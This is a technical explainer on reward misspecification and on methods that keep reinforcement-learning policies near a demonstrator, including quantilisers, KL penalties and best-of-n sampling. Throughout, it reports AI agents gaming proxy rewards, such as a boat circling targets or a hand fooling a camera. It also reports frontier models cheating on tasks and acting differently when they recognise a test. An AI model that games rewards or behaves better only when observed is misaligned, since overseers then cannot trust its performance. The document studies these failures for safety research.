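# Keeping reinforcement learning close to a demonstrator's behaviour when the reward may be wrong

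## Why a policy is kept near demonstrated behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Designers often discount later rewards by counting a reward r at step t as γᵗr, with γ slightly below 1.

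Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise whatever reward its designers supply. The designers usually can't write down or measure what they want, the true reward, so they train on a stand-in, the proxy reward, which they may write by hand or fit to people's judgements. Any difference between the two is reward misspecification. One safeguard is to let the agent improve on the proxy only while its policy stays near the behaviour of a demonstrator, meaning a person, group or system whose actions someone has recorded. Demonstrators have faults, but they seldom do the bizarre things that can score well under a flawed reward.

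### A boat that never finishes the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example. Most people understand the goal of the computer game CoastRunners to be finishing a boat race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

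Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace the failure to reward shaping, or rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives every state a fixed score Φ and rewards a move from s to s′ with exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With no discounting (γ = 1), these rewards sum to zero over any loop back to the starting state, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave new rewards on every lap.

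A reward learned from people can still be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a grasping task in which the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look to the human evaluator as if it had grasped the object.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

A slightly misspecified reward may do no harm while the learner is weak. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution, far from the intended one, that a poorer algorithm would miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea systematically, building nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Four of the proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, four replaced a goal with a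 different measure of the same concept, and one covered only part of the road. The researchers trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, and scored the resulting policies on the true reward.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agents passed a certain size and began to behave in a qualitatively different way.

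In the clearest case, a car has to merge onto a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average velocity instead. Smaller policies merge the car, which slows the other traffic a little, while larger policies stop it on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then don't need to brake, so average velocity rises, but average commute time also rises because the passengers in the stopped car go nowhere.

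Two of the other failures are more debatable because they depend on what the researchers declared as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It counts as a failure because the true reward also includes a political penalty, and early restrictions may be unpopular. In the insulin task, the larger models lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the safer treatment cost more overall, which makes it worse only for a patient whose main concern is expense.

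Not every flawed proxy does damage. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more, though some exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Another Riverraid proxy penalised jerky movement too little, and the trouble came from longer training rather than larger agents. The two rewards rose together at first, but in the later stage, called over-optimisation, the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising.

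Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even under proxies that correlated positively with the true reward. They measured the correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once very early in training and once at its highest proxy score. In the four environments they examined, only the velocity-for-commute proxy had a negative correlation. Validating a reward on ordinary behaviour therefore reveals little about how well it matches the true reward in the situations that optimisation leads to. The formal definition of a correlated proxy has the same limitation, because it is also based on correlation over the situations a known policy reaches.

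Frontier models still game their tasks in late 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, reports that agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for the worst performer, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates may be partly due to models recognising that they are being tested. In a quick, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one environment fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark.

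The link between capability and reward hacking now looks weaker than it did in 2022. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks at least some of the time, but that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) found that studies disagree about frequency, but that exploits were becoming more sophisticated. These findings are compatible with the earlier experiments, because Pan and colleagues changed only the agent's power and kept the reward and training method fixed. Commercial models also differ in how they were trained, which AISI thinks substantially affects cheating.

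### Imitation and its two limits

The first remedy OpenAI listed after the boat race was learning from demonstrations. The vast majority of people try to finish the course, so an agent that imitates them would do the same.

The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy π to predict the demonstrator's next action. Given a record of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them, training makes those actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the record. This method uses no reward, so the agent has none to exploit.

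Cloning has its own weakness, which is that errors compound. Suppose a car must stay on a road for 100 steps. The demonstrator never leaves the road, so the record contains no examples of driving on the verge. At each step on the road, the copy swerves onto the verge with probability 0.001, and suppose it then never finds its way back. The chance of being on the verge after step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which adds up to an expected 4.9 steps on the verge over the 100 steps. A copy that could recover at once would spend only 0.1 steps there. Doubling the road to 200 steps raises the figure for the copy that can't recover to 18.8, almost four times as much. In general, with a small error rate ε and T steps, the expected number of steps on the verge grows roughly as εT²/2 when the copy can't recover and as εT when it can.

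The other limit is that cloning trains a policy only to match the demonstrator, so even a perfect copy would do no better. If the demonstrator usually takes a mediocre action and occasionally a good one, the copy will take each just as often.

### A demonstrator with four actions

A small example makes the trade-off concrete. A demonstrator faces a single decision with four possible actions:

| Action | Demonstrator's probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
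|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.099 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.001 | 10 | −20 |

The proxy matches the true reward for A, B and C. D is an exploit, like the lagoon in the boat race. Its proxy reward is 10, far above the others, but its true reward is −20. The demonstrator's average proxy reward is 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.099 × 3 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.507. Its average true reward is 1.477, since the last term becomes 0.001 × (−20).

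An agent that maximises the proxy always picks D, which has a proxy reward of 10 but a true reward of −20. This is reward hacking, which here means optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below what the reference policy achieves. The reference policy is the one that training keeps the agent close to, usually a learned imitation of the demonstrator. In this example the imitation is perfect. Pure imitation is safe but earns only 1.477, while always picking C would earn 3.

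Imitation and pure maximisation are the two ends of a range. A common way to write down what lies between them is to have the agent maximise

average proxy reward − β × (distance from the reference policy).

With β at zero, the agent ignores the demonstrator and picks D. As β grows very large, the agent becomes a copy of the demonstrator. An intermediate β is meant to shift probability from A towards B and C, which raises both rewards, without putting much on D. If a policy starts by always picking C, each percentage point of probability moved to D adds 0.07 to the proxy reward and subtracts 0.23 from the true reward. Once D's share passes about 6.6%, the agent does worse than the demonstrator.

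The safeguard works here because the demonstrator rarely picks D, which is a bad action even though the proxy does not reflect this. But rare actions are not always bad. C is also uncommon, and it is the best action available, so any penalty on unusual behaviour also discourages the agent from choosing C. If the demonstrator often picked D, staying close to the demonstrator's behaviour would not protect against it.

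### Three reasons for staying near data

Researchers keep policies near existing behaviour for at least three reasons. The same penalty can serve all of them, which is probably why people confuse them.

- **The reward is wrong.** The proxy gives D a 10 when the truth is −20. The agent should keep its distance from D however well it has learned the proxy.
- **The data are sparse.** An agent that learns from a fixed record, as in offline reinforcement learning, has to guess the value of actions that the record barely covers. In a record of 1,000 choices by the demonstrator, D is absent with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Maximisation makes bad guesses worse, because it selects the actions whose value the agent happens to overestimate.
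- **Learning is unstable.** Many algorithms use runs of the current policy to estimate which small change would improve it. The estimate holds only nearby, and a large step can ruin a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, therefore restrains each update relative to the policy just before it.

If a policy is kept near demonstrated behaviour because data are sparse, more data removes the need. If the reason is unstable learning, smaller steps or better estimates remove it. None of these helps when the reward is wrong, and more data can make things worse. In a record of a million choices, D appears about 1,000 times, so the agent learns with great confidence that D's proxy reward is 10, and a maximiser then always picks D.

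Limiting the size of each policy update doesn't help, because many small updates can carry a policy any distance from where it began. Experiments by Pan and colleagues support this. They trained their traffic and COVID agents with PPO, which limits the size of each update, and all four of the sudden collapses in true reward happened in those two environments. Keeping a policy close to a demonstrator addresses a misspecified reward, but keeping it close to its own previous version does not.

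### Measuring the distance

Keeping a policy near demonstrated behaviour requires a measure of distance, and the choice of measure matters. Pan and colleagues tested whether distance from a trusted policy with acceptable performance could identify harmful policies, comparing the policies' action probabilities. They evaluated each detector by the probability that it scores a random harmful policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. A detector based on the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence defined below, reached 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% on the COVID task. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but they are a reason not to treat distance as a direct measure of harm.

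The most common measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). It is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to what the first one does:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)],

where the sum runs over the actions and the natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. For an agent that always picks C, only one term survives, and the divergence from the demonstrator is ln(1/0.099) = 2.31 nats. For an agent that always picks D it is ln(1/0.001) = 6.91 nats.

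The chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself in place of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a)²/π_ref(a) − 1.

The chi-squared divergence is 1/0.099 − 1 = 9.1 for always picking C and 1/0.001 − 1 = 999 for always picking D. So D is about three times as far away as C under KL and about 110 times as far under chi-squared. If the reference policy gives zero probability to an action the agent sometimes takes, both measures are infinite.

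The difference shows most clearly with an agent that cheats only now and then. Suppose it picks D one time in ten and otherwise chooses among A, B and C in the demonstrator's proportions:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1.507 | 1.477 | 0 | 0 |
| D one time in ten | 2.349 | −0.651 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| Always C | 3 | 3 | 2.31 | 9.1 |
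| Always D | 10 | −20 | 6.91 | 999 |

KL places the occasional cheat much nearer to the demonstrator than the agent that always picks C, although the cheat loses money and the other agent does as well as this problem allows. The cheat is a hundred times likelier than the demonstrator to pick D, but KL takes the logarithm of that factor, ln 100 = 4.6, and weights it by the one time in ten that the cheat picks D. Chi-squared uses the full factor of 100, so it places the cheat slightly further away than the agent that always picks C. Neither formula includes the true reward. Both measure how improbable the agent's behaviour would be for the demonstrator, and they differ in how steeply the penalty rises with that improbability.

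Both calculations compare choices made in a single state. Over a longer task, a policy's choices also determine which states it reaches. Its occupancy measure is the fraction of time it spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. On the 100-step road, the demonstrator's occupancy of the verge is zero and the imperfect copy's is 4.9%. On the 200-step road, the copy's is 9.4%, or 18.8 steps. Yet whenever both are on the road, their action probabilities differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. KL and chi-squared can also compare occupancies, using the share of time in each state instead of the probability of each action. This may matter in the boat race. A human player who drifted into the lagoon might well steer much as the agent did for a moment or two, but the agent differs in spending the whole race there.

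## Choosing among the best actions a demonstrator would take

Quantilisation is another compromise between imitating the demonstrator and maximising the proxy reward. A quantiliser ranks actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of those the reference policy would take. With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference policy. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent increasingly picks only the highest-ranked actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method in *Quantilizers* (2016), and MIRI's *New paper* summarises the results.

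### The quantiliser and its guarantee

The "top fraction" is measured by probability under the reference policy, not by the number of actions. We can lay the actions end to end along a line of length 1, from highest proxy reward to lowest, giving each a length equal to its probability under that policy. A quantiliser picks a point uniformly at random from the first stretch of length q and takes the action at that point. An action wholly inside the stretch gets probability π_ref(a)/q, one that extends past its end gets less, and the rest get zero.

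In the four-action example, D comes first with a length of 0.001, and C comes next with 0.099. Together they fill the top tenth, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks D 1% of the time and C 99% of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 20 = 2.77.

| q | Chance of D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 1.507 | 1.477 |
| 0.4 | 0.25% | 2.27 | 2.19 |
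| 0.1 | 1% | 3.07 | 2.77 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | −20 |

In the table, the proxy reward keeps rising as q falls, but the true reward peaks at q = 0.1. Below about q = 0.015, the agent does worse than the demonstrator. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises quantilisation for this reason: lowering q seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the agent fails, which may happen suddenly.

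What the designers get in return is a bound that holds without their knowing which action is the exploit. Let the hidden cost c(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward of action a, and suppose that it is never negative. The construction ensures that π_q(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

Σ π_q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(a)c(a).

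The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. In the example, only D has a hidden cost, which is 30. The demonstrator's expected hidden cost is 0.001 × 30 = 0.03, and the quantiliser's with q = 0.1 is 0.3, exactly the maximum the bound allows. If the demonstrator's expected hidden cost is already large, ten times that amount may be intolerable.

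Taylor also proved that no policy with the same protection can earn more proxy reward. Suppose the designers require the agent's expected hidden cost to be at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, whatever the hidden costs are. Any single action might carry all of the cost, so the agent must keep π(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/q for every action. It earns the most proxy reward under those caps by raising the probability of the highest-scoring action to its cap, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantiliser does. A commenter in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem, rather than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, the important part of Taylor's work. The theorem suits designers who have a policy they know to be safe but know nothing about the hidden costs except that they aren't negative.

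The cap limits the largest probability ratio, which is different from limiting KL divergence. The agent that picked D one time in ten was only 0.37 nats from the demonstrator, yet it made D a hundred times more likely. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 is much further away, at ln 10 = 2.30 nats, but makes nothing more than ten times more likely. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* relates the two measures through Rényi divergence, a family of distances with an adjustable order. At order 1 it equals the KL divergence, and at infinite order it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio. Maximising the proxy minus an infinite-order penalty produces a quantiliser, while using order 1 produces the KL-penalised policy familiar from language-model training.

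### When to imitate, quantilise or optimise

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy may overstate an action's value but never understate it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption. In its "robust reward problem", the true reward is the sum of the proxy U, which the agent sees, and a hidden reward I. The demonstrator's average hidden reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the written reward, but must then show it in the demonstrations. The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case true reward across all hidden rewards that satisfy the −k bound.

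When the hidden reward can't exceed zero, as in Taylor's setting, a quantiliser has the best guarantee, which is its average proxy reward minus k/q. If the hidden reward can be as high as a positive number c, the guarantee falls by c(1 − q)/q, but quantilisation is still the best choice.

The designers still have to choose q, and the right value depends on k. In the four-action example, with hidden rewards of at most zero, the best guarantee works out as follows:

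| Largest average hidden cost the demonstrator may incur (k) | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.007 | Always D |
| 0.007 to 0.107 | q = 0.1 |
| 0.107 to 0.507 | q = 0.4 |
| Above 0.507 | Imitation |

The first row makes sense because, if the demonstrator's average hidden cost k were below 0.007, D's own cost would be below 0.007/0.001 = 7, and D would be worth more than C. But k is 0.03. Designers who estimated it at 0.006, too low by a factor of five, would choose D every time and get −20. They have no direct way to check their estimate, because k is an average of the cost they failed to write down.

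Carey's other two cases are less favourable to quantilisers. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits have none, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation, which can lose no more than the limit, or pure imitation, which can lose no more than k on average. If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

A quantiliser can do badly when actions have hidden benefits, because it may drop those actions. Suppose A, the demonstrator's usual choice, has a hidden benefit of 10 and C has a hidden cost of 60. The demonstrator gains 0.60 × 10 − 0.099 × 60 = 0.06 on average. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 never picks A and picks C 99% of the time, so it loses more than 59 on average. If the benefit and the cost were both a thousand times larger, the demonstrator would still come out ahead, but the quantiliser would lose a thousand times as much. MIRI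 lists the same weakness among Taylor's findings, saying that quantilisers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey's analysis also counts against the common practice of scoring each action on both imitation and optimisation and taking the best. When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, the demonstrator has zero probability of choosing any exact value. An agent that always outputs one value therefore makes it infinitely more likely than the demonstrator did, and its worst-case loss has no limit, whereas a quantiliser is safe partly because it randomises.

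### Three tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy:

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Position towards the right at each step | −1 per time step |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled |
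| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Carey and a student volunteer played Hopper for about four hours to make the demonstrations. The pinball games came from an existing public dataset.

Carey applied quantilisation to whole episodes, ranking the demonstrations by proxy reward, keeping the top fraction q and imitating those with behavioural cloning. The plotted results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds, although the methods section gives a narrower range of 0.125 to 0.5. For comparison, Carey trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a standard reinforcement learning agent on the proxy alone.

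In all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agents got a high proxy reward but a low true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball and let it bounce indefinitely. The quantilisers got a higher true reward than these agents did.

The quantilisers did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract states that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the optimisers but not of imitation. Carey plots the scores but does not list them, so the sizes of these gaps are approximate.

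The results don't match the theory either. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden reward can't exceed zero, yet quantilisation worked best in Hopper. This is probably because leaning forward goes with hopping well in human play, so filtering by the flawed proxy also selected better demonstrations. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't clearly raise even the proxy reward, which suggests that the problem was in the imitation. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantiliser, while the trained ones only approximate it from a sample of demonstrations. The samples were also small, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

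The results come from three small environments from 2019, and they are stronger evidence against optimising a bad proxy than for quantilising over imitating.

### Repeated decisions

The guarantee weakens when an agent quantilises each decision in a series. With q = 0.1, each choice is at most ten times as likely as it was for the demonstrator. These ratios multiply, so a series of ten choices can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

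In the four-action example, suppose that C draws a little from a shared reserve, A and B top it up, and ten draws in a row would empty it, with disastrous results. The demonstrator has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, of picking only C or D ten times in a row, whereas the quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks C or D every time.

The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of choices. If each decision instead causes its own hidden harm, regardless of the others, then the expected harm from each is at most ten times the demonstrator's, and so is the expected total.

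One remedy is to quantilise whole series of decisions, as Carey did with whole episodes. The factor-of-ten limit then covers every harm, including harm from combinations of decisions, but the agent gains much less. Over ten decisions with harms that add up, the demonstrator's total true reward is 14.8. Quantilising each decision at q = 0.1 raises it to 27.7, whereas picking from the top tenth of the demonstrator's ten-step series raises it only to 16.4. The gain is smaller because the demonstrator's best series out of ten is usually only slightly luckier than average, far short of ten good choices in a row.

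A later generalisation looks for a middle way. It applies to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties attached to states, and it compares policies by their occupancy measures. The agent maximises

average proxy reward − η × (largest ratio of its occupancy of any state to the reference policy's),

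where η is the reference policy's average hidden penalty. Ten unusual choices no longer count as a departure of 10¹⁰ unless they make the agent visit some state that much more often.

This works only if the state records whatever the harm depends on. For example, the formula heavily penalises a policy that empties the reserve, because the policy visits the "empty" state vastly more often than the demonstrator does, but it can do so only if the state includes the reserve's level. When the designers know how actions lead from state to state, they can compute the best policy efficiently by linear programming. With ordinary discounting, that policy depends only on the current state.

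### How much selection, and from what

Picking from the top fraction q of actions takes log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 3.3 bits for the top tenth and about 10 for the top thousandth. Some critics conclude that a quantiliser is just an optimiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. They argue that an optimiser with n bits of output can name any one of 2ⁿ strategies, and if those strategies are a random sample from some distribution, the best of them will usually fall in about the top 1/2ⁿ. The two kinds of agent would then perform about equally well, give or take a fixed number of bits. On this view, quantilisation adds nothing to the older and disappointing idea of restricting what an AI system can output.

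The equivalence is sound, but the safety comes from the distribution the actions are drawn from, which the equivalence leaves out. Nearly all random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so a quantiliser over random commands needs an extremely small q to make coffee, and with that much selection it may find almost any behaviour. If people operating the robot by remote control make coffee half the time, a quantiliser over their actions can do better than they do with q = 0.25. That is two bits of selection, which can't make any strange action more than four times as likely as it was for them.

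*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such trusted distributions would come from. The approach is also limited on tasks that the demonstrator almost never manages. If people succeed once in a million attempts, an agent needs q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and the bound on its hidden cost becomes a million times theirs. A commenter in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* gives curing cancer as an example and argues that designers who want an unlikely result can't also restrict the agent to likely actions. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a milder case, in which a machine can solve Sudoku puzzles by its own method but not by a human one. Its imitation of a human will rarely fill in the grid correctly, and neither will a quantiliser built on that imitation.

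Another proposal also discards the highest-scoring actions. In the four-action example, discarding the top 0.1% would remove D, so the agent would always take C, for a true reward of 3. The same commenter thinks this is fine for modest tasks if the disasters are all edge cases at the extreme top of the ranking. A participant in *Explained simply quantilizers* doubts it would help much in practice because they expect the lower band to contain bad actions too.

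Sources also disagree somewhat about agents that build or modify other agents. An agent that settles for any good-enough result might get it by building a maximiser. MIRI argues in its summary that a quantiliser can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser would be bizarre under the reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds a successor. Both can be right, because the protection lasts only while such steps are rare under the reference distribution.

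### Best-of-n sampling

GreaterWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Participants in *Explained simply quantilizers* nevertheless say that one can be built today by training a model to imitate people, sampling from it to estimate the score that marks the top fraction q, and then sampling until an action passes that score. The last step takes an average of 1/q samples per action. They add that best-of-n sampling, which draws n samples and takes the one with the highest score, is simpler and almost as good. Developers use it widely with language models because it needs no further training.

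A formula from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, shows how close the two methods are. Let F be the probability that one sample from the reference policy scores no higher than action a, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns a when all n samples score no higher than a but not all of them score lower. If no two actions have the same score, the probability of this is

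π_n(a) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

The slope of xⁿ between 0 and 1 is at most n, and F − F⁻ = π_ref(a), so π_n(a) ≤ n π_ref(a). Best-of-n therefore has the same bound on hidden cost as a quantiliser with q = 1/n.

Best-of-n sampling gains less from that allowance. In the four-action example, best-of-10 picks D 1.0% of the time, like the quantiliser with q = 0.1, but it picks C only 64% of the time and B 34%. Its true reward is 2.42, compared with 2.77 for the quantiliser. Taking more samples lowers the true reward, as a smaller q does, to 0.81 for best-of-100 and −11.5 for best-of-1,000.

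Researchers often state the distance between best-of-n and the reference policy as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. For best-of-10 in the four-action example, it gives 1.40 nats, while the true divergence is 1.24. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs. The policy can at most pick the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69 nats, however large n is, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

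The formula fails when the same output is likely to appear more than once among the n samples. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Any particular long passage of text is very improbable, so the formula is usually accurate for long text, but it can be far off for short answers or a robot with a few possible moves. For these cases, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator based on the reference probability of the output that best-of-n selects. Tens of thousands of numerical trials suggest that the estimator's average never understates the true divergence, but Beirami and colleagues have not proved this.

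They also showed that the output of best-of-n gets a higher proxy score than a fresh sample from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 100. Going from n = 10 to n = 100 therefore raises this limit by only eight percentage points, while the bound on hidden harm rises from 10 to 100 times the reference policy's.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that increasing n at first raised a language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then lowered it. "Soft" best-of-n helps by picking one of the n samples at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score, so one overrated sample doesn't decide the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. When the dynamics were under-responsive,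 the rate of safely completed tasks rose from 48.7% to 53.0% and safety violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. The improvements were similar with over-responsive dynamics.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the soft version converges on the KL-penalised policy as n grows, with the remaining divergence shrinking in proportion to 1/n. Extra samples therefore bring the agent closer to a fixed compromise between reward and distance from the demonstrator, whereas with ordinary best-of-n they keep pushing it towards the highest-scoring action. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges methods by how often their outputs win pairwise comparisons, instead of by average true reward. Ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by that measure, but the paper gives a simple variant that provably eliminates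 it without losing statistical performance.

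## Building the reference policy from demonstrations

The guarantees for quantilisers and best-of-n sampling compare an agent with its reference policy rather than with the demonstrator. In the four-action example the imitation was perfect, so the two were identical. In practice, designers fit the reference policy to a finite record of what the demonstrator did. An agent can then stay close to that policy while doing things the demonstrator never would.

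### Fitting the policy

Behavioural cloning makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which, as *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) notes, is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence. With a long enough record, the divergence in each state is

KL(demonstrator‖reference) = Σ π_dem(a) ln π_dem(a) − Σ π_dem(a) ln π_ref(a),

and cloning minimises its average over the states the demonstrator visited. The first sum doesn't depend on the reference policy. The second is the average log-probability that the reference policy gives to the demonstrator's actions, so raising it lowers the divergence.

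In robotics, actions are usually continuous, such as the torques at a robot's joints. A common model is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over actions. Training moves the mean towards the recorded action and sets the variance to match the remaining errors.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Pretraining fits the model to a large body of text by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of −ln π(next token | text so far). Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of example responses, so that the model imitates good answers rather than text in general. Developers commonly use the fine-tuned model as the reference policy for reinforcement learning, though some experiments use the pretrained model.

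Fitting the reference policy to demonstrations controls KL(demonstrator‖reference), and *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds this divergence using the theoretical guarantee for behavioural cloning. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning controls KL(agent‖reference). Designers want to limit KL(agent‖demonstrator), but *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that nobody can calculate it without access to the demonstrator's policy.

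*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows with a two-outcome example that limiting the first two divergences does not limit the third. In it, a demonstrator can take a safe action or a harmful one and always takes the safe one. The reference policy takes the harmful one 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the reference policy exactly.

| Divergence | Value in nats |
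|---|---|
| KL(demonstrator‖reference) | −ln 0.995 = 0.005 |
| KL(agent‖reference) | 0 |
| KL(agent‖demonstrator) | Infinite |

Unlike distance on a map, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be far from each other.

A short record of demonstrations may not reveal that the reference policy gives a harmful action too much probability. Suppose the demonstrator never takes the action, but the reference policy takes it with probability 1/200. A record of 100 choices is then only 1.65 times as probable under a policy that never takes the action as under the reference policy. Yet an agent that always takes it has a KL divergence from the reference policy of only ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats per choice.

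### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

A robot that is still learning often reaches states that no demonstration covers. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that Gaussian policies cloned from demonstrations become overconfident in such states. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the cloned policy's variance was small along the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere. The training likelihood covers only recorded states, so nothing keeps the variance up in the others.

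This overconfidence distorts the KL penalty. If the agent's distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference policy's has μ₀ and σ₀, then

KL(agent‖reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose that the agent's standard deviation σ is 0.1 and its mean is 0.5 away from the clone's. If the clone's standard deviation σ₀ is also 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats. If σ₀ is 0.01, the divergence is about 1,297 nats. The gradient used to update the policy contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀², which grows a hundredfold. The penalty then outweighs the reward and pulls the agent towards the clone's mean in states where that mean is little more than a guess.

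To test this mechanism, Rudner and colleagues fixed the clone's mean at a function that achieved 60% of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the agents' returns stagnated or collapsed. Still smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

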